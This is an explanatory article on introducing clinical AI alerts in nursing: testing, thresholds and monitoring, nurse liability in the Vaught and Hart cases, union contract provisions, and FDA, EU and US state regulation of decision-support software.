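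Nobody has yet shown that the drills work. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial with at least 150 medical students, some working without AI, some with AI, and some with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. The trial would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make people reject good advice, though students answering multiple-choice questions would be weak evidence of how nurses behave on a ward.

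Experts also disagree about what to measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers focus too much on trust and reliance and can miss whether a tool helps clinicians care for patients. A nurse might disregard a risk score and still benefit because it prompted her to look at a patient sooner. This is a good reason not to judge a tool by a drill alone, but a hospital still needs to know how nurses respond to a wrong score before the tool goes live, rather than learn it from real errors.

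### Setting the threshold and training staff

The silent run shows how many alerts each possible threshold would produce, so the hospital can compare the workload with the staff time available. The sensitive setting in the earlier example produces 114 alerts per 1,000 patient-days, or about three and a half a day on a full 30-bed ward. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is about 35 minutes of nursing time a day. The nurses and doctors who will respond to the alerts should help choose the threshold, because they will have to deal with both the false alerts and the missed patients.

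A statistical formula can't choose a tool's threshold for the hospital. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* (Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues, 2025) examines a score, developed by researchers in Singapore, that rates emergency patients' risk of dying within 30 days from 0 to 59. One study set the threshold at 26 as the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. Methods of this kind usually weight sensitivity and specificity equally, although missing a dying patient is much worse than seeing a healthier one early.

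Under the proposed rule, the software would suggest moving patients who score 26 or higher up one triage category and everyone else down one. Read literally, the rule would produce a suggestion to change the nurse's first choice for nearly every patient. The nurse makes the final decision, but rejecting a suggestion takes time, which is scarce at a triage desk. If the software suggested no change for a middle range of scores, the nurse would have fewer suggestions to consider.

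Training should cover the specific tool nurses will use. According to Borycki and colleagues, the causes of unsafe AI include failures to explain how a system works, what its limits are and what to do about an error. For a deterioration score, a nurse needs to know which readings it uses, how old they can be and whom to call when she disagrees with it. Practice cases from the simulation can then show whether she can apply that knowledge.

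Hoelscher and Pugh (2025), in *N.U.R.S.E.S. embracing artificial intelligence*, offer a more general syllabus in AI literacy for nurses, which covers the basics, strategic use, pitfalls, skills, ethics and shaping future tools. The syllabus is sensible, but the article is a guide and doesn't test whether nurses who follow it make fewer mistakes.

Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, reviewed 38 studies and found only two with a randomised or quasi-experimental design. Most of the others were surveys, interviews or prototypes. The reviewers recommend pilot testing and gradual introduction, which is reasonable with so little experimental evidence.

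### Starting on a few units

Introducing a tool on a few units first limits the harm from a fault and leaves other units for comparison. Drawing lots to decide which units go first makes the comparison fairer than starting with the keenest units, and turns the rollout into a small stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost. The hospital can then compare how soon patients get help on units with and without the tool.

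Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue that a randomised trial of the Singapore score would not be feasible. Getting consent in an emergency is difficult, sicker patients may be less likely to agree, and the nurse's judgement is part of the triage category that the score would adjust. The team instead planned a six-month silent run, followed by use alongside the existing system. Their objections are strong for a trial that randomises individual patients but weaker for one that randomises time periods. An emergency department could randomly choose the weeks in which nurses see the score. Nurses might still apply what they learned from the score in the weeks without it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

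### What to monitor after go-live

Once staff see the output, it changes what they do, so some figures become harder to read than they were in the silent run.

| Measure | Reason to investigate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per nurse per shift | A rise without sicker patients | An average can hide one overloaded ward |
| Overrides | Staff dismiss nearly all alerts, or nearly none | Many overrides are correct |
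| Positive predictive value | A fall below the silent-run figure | Early treatment makes correct warnings look false |
| Missed cases | More deteriorations with no earlier warning | Small monthly numbers vary by chance |
| Differences between patient groups | One group has more missed cases | Too few cases in small groups |
| Results before and after an update | A sudden change in any other measure | A seasonal change at the same time |

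Suppose 20 patients would deteriorate without intervention and the tool flags 16 of them. Nurses act on the warnings and prevent six of the deteriorations. The records then show 14 deteriorations, ten of them flagged, so the tool's sensitivity seems to have fallen from 80% to 71% because its warnings helped. The number of unflagged deteriorations is still four, so that count is better to follow.

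To find these cases, reviewers should look at every death, cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care, whether or not an alert came first. Two people should judge each case separately, because reviewers disagree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that marks possible errors in red. Two human raters had agreement scores of only 0.22 to 0.29 on what counted as an error, where 1 is perfect agreement.

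That team also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still showing, both overall and for each clinician. Towards the end of the study, the clinicians who had left the most warnings in red began to get worse again, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention to the tool. An average across all staff could have hidden this.

A tool's accuracy can differ widely between patient groups. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that the KATE triage system was 78.5% accurate for adults and 67.1% for children, and that few hospitals or developers track such differences consistently. If one patient in ten belongs to a group, 62 deteriorations will include about six from it, and the estimated sensitivity for that group could be off by more than 30 percentage points. Pooling results over a year or across several hospitals would give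 a more useful estimate.

After a software update, the hospital should repeat a shortened version of the earlier tests. It can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases and on current patients, then compare the results before staff see the new output. Changes to the EHR can matter as much as changes to the model. A new flowsheet, a renamed row or the introduction of ambient documentation can alter the model's inputs, as the image format did in the kidney study, so whoever plans such a change should tell the people responsible for the tool.

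### When to switch a tool off

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor, change and retire models in practice, so a hospital has to write its own stopping rule. It should do this before go-live, while nobody has an interest in defending the tool. For the early warning system in the silent-run example, used on two full 30-bed wards, a rule could be:

- **Switch off the same day** if the data feed fails, the vendor changes the model without notice, or a wrong output contributes to serious harm.
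- **Pause** if unflagged deteriorations reach 14 in a month. The silent run predicts about seven, and an unchanged tool would reach 14 by chance about once in five years.
- **Withdraw** if the team can't find and fix the cause within 30 days, or if after six months patients get help no sooner than on units without the tool.

The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital with fewer deteriorations would have to count over several months. A stricter rule would remove bad tools sooner but also interrupt good ones more often, and switching off a useful warning can harm patients. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, such as a point score that nurses still practise using. It also needs to name one person on every shift who can switch the tool off without waiting for a committee. When the tool is off, the hospital needs to tell staff, because a nurse may otherwise take a missing marker to mean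 that her patient is safe.

### How many hospitals check their tools?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of US hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI, 82% said they had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% said they had checked all or most of them. The corresponding figures were 74% and 57% for bias, and 79% and 58% for checks after go-live. Most of the remaining hospitals said they did not know whether anyone had checked.

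*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but a somewhat broader group of hospitals. It found that 46.7% carried out all three checks on most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of them to that extent. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% were already using generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one. The hospitals that did all three were more likely to plan to start within the next year, possibly because careful hospitals take longer to adopt it.

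These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their tools. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through the person in charge of IT, who has some reason to report good practice. Checks on data from the wider health system also counted, so a group of 20 hospitals could answer yes for all of them after testing at one. Respondents did not have to say whether they had done a silent run, how many cases it included or what they did with the result.

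Hospitals in the survey also reported who was responsible for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues don't list bedside nurses among the answers, so the survey can't show how often nurses who use a tool help decide whether to keep it.

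## Who answers for an error when software advised the nurse?

Nurses may have little say in whether a hospital keeps a tool, but they can lose their licences or go on trial after an error made with one.

### The wrong drug from the cabinet

On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey. Murphey was 75 and had come in with a brain bleed, but she was improving and staff were preparing to discharge her. She needed a scan and was claustrophobic, according to CBS News, so she had a prescription for the drug.

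The drug was in a computerised cabinet. Vaught typed "VE" but didn't find Versed; she should have searched for its generic name, midazolam. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she then used the override, which unlocked a much wider range of drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Vaught injected it and left Murphey to be scanned. By the time anyone discovered the mistake, Murphey was brain-dead, and she died the next day.

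Prosecutors called the override reckless. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used overrides every day and could not get even a bag of fluids without one. She said an upgrade to the hospital's EHR had slowed the cabinets, and that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get round the delays. A former colleague testifying for the prosecution confirmed the delays and said nurses could override to avoid them. Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the problem weeks before Murphey's death.

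If overrides were routine, using one hardly set Vaught apart from her colleagues. The stronger evidence against her concerned what she did afterwards. She missed several warning signs, including that vecuronium is a powder and Versed a liquid. She told the nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted" and had not double-checked the drug.

On 25 March 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). Broadly, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice a risk she plainly should have noticed. Her lawyer had argued that she could not have recklessly ignored the warning signs if she honestly believed she had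 the right drug. The jury may have accepted that, but an honest belief was no defence to the lesser charge. A nurse who follows a wrong AI recommendation usually believes it too, so in principle she could face the same charge if her mistake was bad enough.

The judge gave Vaught three years' probation, after which the court would erase the conviction (KFF Health News, *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*). She had already lost her licence. Vanderbilt received no punishment, although it had not reported the error to regulators as the law required and had told the medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes. A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital carried "a heavy burden of responsibility". One of the department's lawyers said the department could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence.

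The American Nurses Association called the conviction a "dangerous precedent" that would make nurses less willing to report mistakes, leaving hospitals unaware of problems they need to fix. Prosecutors said the case was about one careless nurse, not the whole profession. This section has no figures on whether nurses reported fewer errors afterwards. One travelling nurse, Theresa Collins, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override a cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if the patient had to wait. Her caution might prevent another mix-up, but it could also delay a drug that a patient needs urgently.

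### Fluids for a dialysis patient

Vaught overrode a software block, whereas Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, got into trouble for refusing to follow an alert's prompt. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported his case in 2026, a few years after it happened.

Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis alert appeared in the hospital's system. The charge nurse told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, which was the protocol.

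When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Healthy kidneys get rid of extra fluid, but hers were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding much fluid.

This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on an individual case. It told the magazine that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The alert may have been right, because a dialysis patient with low blood pressure can have sepsis. If so, the mistake was to go straight from the alert to a standard treatment without checking for kidney failure, and a more accurate sepsis model would not have prevented it.

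Hart could also have been wrong. Doctors sometimes give fluids to dialysis patients with sepsis, and a long argument could have delayed treatment the woman needed. In this case the doctor happened to be within earshot, but a hospital needs a quick way to get a doctor's decision whenever a nurse objects.

### What protects a nurse who refuses?

Nurses are used to questioning a doctor's order that looks unsafe, and refusing to act on an alert is much the same. Refusing is riskier for the nurse because it needs an explanation, while following the protocol looks correct in the chart whatever happens. If the patient gets worse after a refusal, the nurse has to show that she had a good reason at the time. Recording the reason immediately ("dialysis catheter, risk of fluid overload, doctor informed") helps both her and the next person who reads the chart.

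The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a position statement from February 2026, recommends that hospitals set up clear routes for escalating a nurse's disagreement with an AI tool. It says that following advice she thinks is wrong can cause a nurse moral distress. But a nurse cannot enforce the recommendation against her employer.

Texas law gives nurses some protection. Nurses who believe an assignment would breach their duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor", a request for review by other nurses, and employers may not retaliate against them for it. This helps with a dispute over a whole shift's assignment, but a committee that meets later cannot decide whether to open a drip now. For urgent decisions like that, a hospital could let any nurse pause an alert-driven protocol until a doctor has seen the patient, with a time limit of perhaps ten minutes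 so that a patient who needs treatment isn't left waiting.

### Who can be liable?

An injured American patient usually seeks compensation through a civil claim and can sue several parties at once. The table shows how the general rules would apply to an imagined version of Hart's case, in which he gave the fluids and the woman's lungs filled.

| Party | Grounds for a claim | The patient's argument | The likely defence |
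|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Less care than a reasonable nurse would take | Hart saw the catheter and knew the danger | He followed an order and a protocol |
| Hospital | Its employees' negligence, or its own poor choices of tool, protocol or staffing | The protocol led to fluids without a check for kidney failure | The protocol suits most patients, and staff may depart from it |
| Maker | A defective product, or a missing warning | The alert did not mention the patient's dialysis | The alert only flagged possible sepsis, and clinicians chose the treatment |

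Each of the three defences places responsibility on somebody else, and each is partly reasonable. Claims against software makers have an extra difficulty, because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. A vendor's contract with the hospital may also limit what the vendor has to pay.

Nurses answer to nursing boards as well as civil courts. A board can take away a nurse's licence but has no such power over a software company. In Tennessee, investigators thought both the nurse and the hospital were at fault, but the nurse lost her career while the hospital settled with the family and kept operating.

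### Should the nurse have to verify everything?

Hospitals and many professional bodies assume that a person will check what the software produces. Santelli (2026), executive director of the New York branch of the American Nurses Association, calls the nurse "the last line of defense" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nursing Practice*. Santelli writes that nurses are legally and ethically accountable for their decisions, whatever the AI advised.

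There are good reasons for this view. The nurse is with the patient and can notice things the software has no data on, such as a catheter or a change in skin colour. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly work from the record, which leaves out how a patient walks or answers questions. Nurses would also have less reason to check the patient themselves if they could blame the software for any mistake.

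The American Academy of Nursing quotes a passage from the national association's 2025 code of ethics under which nurses should stay informed about technologies, acknowledge their possible harms, and make sure that nurses have a voice when health systems make decisions. Nurses can carry out these duties only if hospitals include them in those decisions. The academy wants nurses involved in buying AI tools and monitoring them afterwards, and it wants every hospital's AI policy to require human oversight.

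The main objection to making nurses check all software output is that they don't have time. In an invented example, if software produced a total of 12 scores, summaries and suggestions for each of a nurse's five patients, and each took two minutes to check, the checking would take two hours of a 12-hour shift. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to assess each one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care team.

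Checking also doesn't work as well as the rule assumes. Nurses in the Ohio State experiment often missed wrong predictions, and a nurse can't tell from one patient that a model misses most sepsis cases. The hospital has to find that out by testing the model on its own patients.

Unions also argue that a hospital has less reason to pay for a better tool if the current one saves money and nurses take the blame for its errors. National Nurses United wants employers and developers to prove that a tool is safe before nurses have to use it. Nancy Hagans, president of the New York State Nurses Association, said that hospitals sometimes bypass safeguards that used to apply to new medical technology. Members of her union told the New York City Council in November 2025 that some of the city's large private hospital systems were spending on AI while their units were short of staff.

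Hospitals answer that AI can save nurses time. Mount Sinai says that Sofiya, an AI agent that phones patients before heart procedures, saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about 40 hours a month, a quarter of one full-time job. Denash Forbes, who has nursed there for 37 years, testified that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. If the time spent checking hasn't been subtracted from the 200 hours, the real saving is smaller.

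Hospitals usually say that decisions stay with clinicians. This gives a nurse like Hart grounds to refuse the software's advice, but it also lets a hospital argue after an accident that the software only advised and the nurse decided. The assurance is fair to nurses only if they have enough time and information to decide differently.

A fairer division would hold the nurse responsible for what a careful nurse could have noticed in the time available, such as the wrong patient's name on a summary or a catheter under the collarbone. The hospital would be responsible for the choice of tool, its threshold, the protocol attached to it and staffing, and the maker for defects and known limits it did not disclose. The ordinary legal test of a "reasonable nurse" already allows this, but people disagree about what a court or nursing board would expect such a nurse to catch at four in the morning with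 six patients.

### What unions have won

Some nurses have tried to settle these questions in their contracts. At UC Davis Health in California, the union contract allowed Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, to demand a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton in 2023. BioButton is a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, and the hospital tried it on a bone marrow transplant unit.

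Beebe asked how the device worked on different body types and how fast nurses had to respond, and says managers had few clear answers. Managers told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain, but Beebe pointed out that vital signs change late in that kind of stroke, after slurred speech or drowsiness. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The contract let nurses raise the problem early but did not stop the trial, and the hospital seems to have based its decision on its own comparison.

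Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, won stronger terms after a 41-day strike that ended in February 2026. According to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), the hospital must meet the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care, and it may not require nurses to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. The second provision would have applied to Hart's case if "overrides" covers a charge nurse who insists on following an alert.

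A test of the first provision came within months. In May, Montefiore told 12 nurses that it was eliminating their jobs from 12 July. They did utilisation review, checking that the hospital had coded patients' treatment so that insurers would pay. The work went to a contractor, Datavant. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported that the union blamed AI for the layoffs. The union filed a grievance because the hospital had not met with it first, and has since filed another because it suspects that managers are doing work the contract reserves for union members.

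Montefiore calls the tool a "nonclinical program" that helps with paperwork, and its executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses. By that account, the AI provision may not apply. The provision's protection depends on someone knowing whether a contractor uses AI, and the hospital has no reason to ask. A future contract could require the hospital to get that information from its suppliers and share it with the union.

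In October, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh also ratified a contract with AI guardrails, which *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) calls a first. Staffing was the bigger issue in the negotiations, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). Contracts like these protect only the nurses they cover, and most American nurses don't belong to a union.

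### Which software does the FDA regulate?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need its permission before selling them. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

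1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory test or monitoring device.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

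Registered nurses count as health professionals here. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA treats urgent uses differently. It assumes that a user making a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and it cites automation bias as a reason. This is awkward for any hospital policy that relies on a nurse to verify a sepsis alert.

| Software | Regulated as a device? | Reason |
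|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert based on the patient's record | Yes | It gives a specific warning for an urgent decision |
| Deterioration alert based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings | Yes | Repeated readings form a pattern, and the decision is urgent |
| Drug-interaction or allergy warning | No, if the user can review its basis | It compares the order with established references |
| Help with assembling discharge papers | No, if the user can review its basis | It summarises medical information for a professional |
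| Suggestion of one antibiotic | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is appropriate | A professional still considers the suggestion, and the use is not on the urgent list |

The FDA issued this version on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation". Lawyers disagree about how much changed. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington sees no fundamental shift, because the agency kept many of its existing policies. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA didn't ask for public comment before making them. For nurses, the important point is that sepsis and deterioration alerts are still regulated.

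Regulation has often come after adoption. Hundreds of hospitals had turned on Epic's first sepsis model before the FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis, made by another company, in 2024. The FDA's guidance is not binding. Even a cleared device can fail if its threshold is badly chosen or the ward has too few nurses, and the FDA does not oversee either.

Much of the software nurses use during a shift falls outside the device rules, including scheduling software and the paperwork tool at Montefiore. Software that drafts discharge summaries can too, although a summary that wrongly records a drug as given could hurt a patient. The FDA is still deciding how to handle generative AI that does count as a device. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026), and it received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

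The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business lobby whose members include device makers, AI developers and hospitals. It supports judging a tool by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that it is neither regulated like a commercial device nor left unregulated (according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

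### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more duties on the hospital. Its "high-risk" category includes AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, systems that triage emergency patients, and software that monitors or evaluates workers. Makers must test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell staff before using it.

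As adopted, the Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for triage and worker monitoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Guides written when the Act passed give only the earlier dates, so hospitals should check the latest official text for their deadlines.

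The Act does not decide who compensates an injured patient. A separate EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. For products sold after that date, a patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. A nurse's liability still depends on national law.

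### Bias rules and state laws in the United States

A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals and others that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from decision-support tools. It covers more software than the device rules do, because it applies to the hospital's use of a tool. The American Academy of Nursing notes that enforcement is unclear and that many organisations lack the expertise to audit their tools. The rule does not address errors that affect all patients equally.

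State legislatures have been more active on AI than Congress. All 50 states considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 passed a total of about 100 measures, though few concern nursing. Oregon barred AI agents from using nursing titles, so a company there can't call its software a "registered nurse". Utah requires people in licensed occupations to disclose generative AI before they use it to communicate with a patient. Both laws help patients know when they are dealing with AI, but neither establishes who is responsible if its advice is wrong.

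In 2024 Kentucky became the first state to protect health workers from criminal charges over medical errors, a change ECRI welcomed in *Kentucky law prevents practitioners from being criminally charged for medical errors*. Patients can still sue, and the protection does not cover gross negligence or wanton or intentional misconduct (Byrd and Virgin, 2024). Because a jury convicted Vaught of gross neglect, it is far from certain that the law would have spared her a trial. It would more clearly protect a nurse who gave fluids after a sepsis alert and had no visible catheter to warn her against it.
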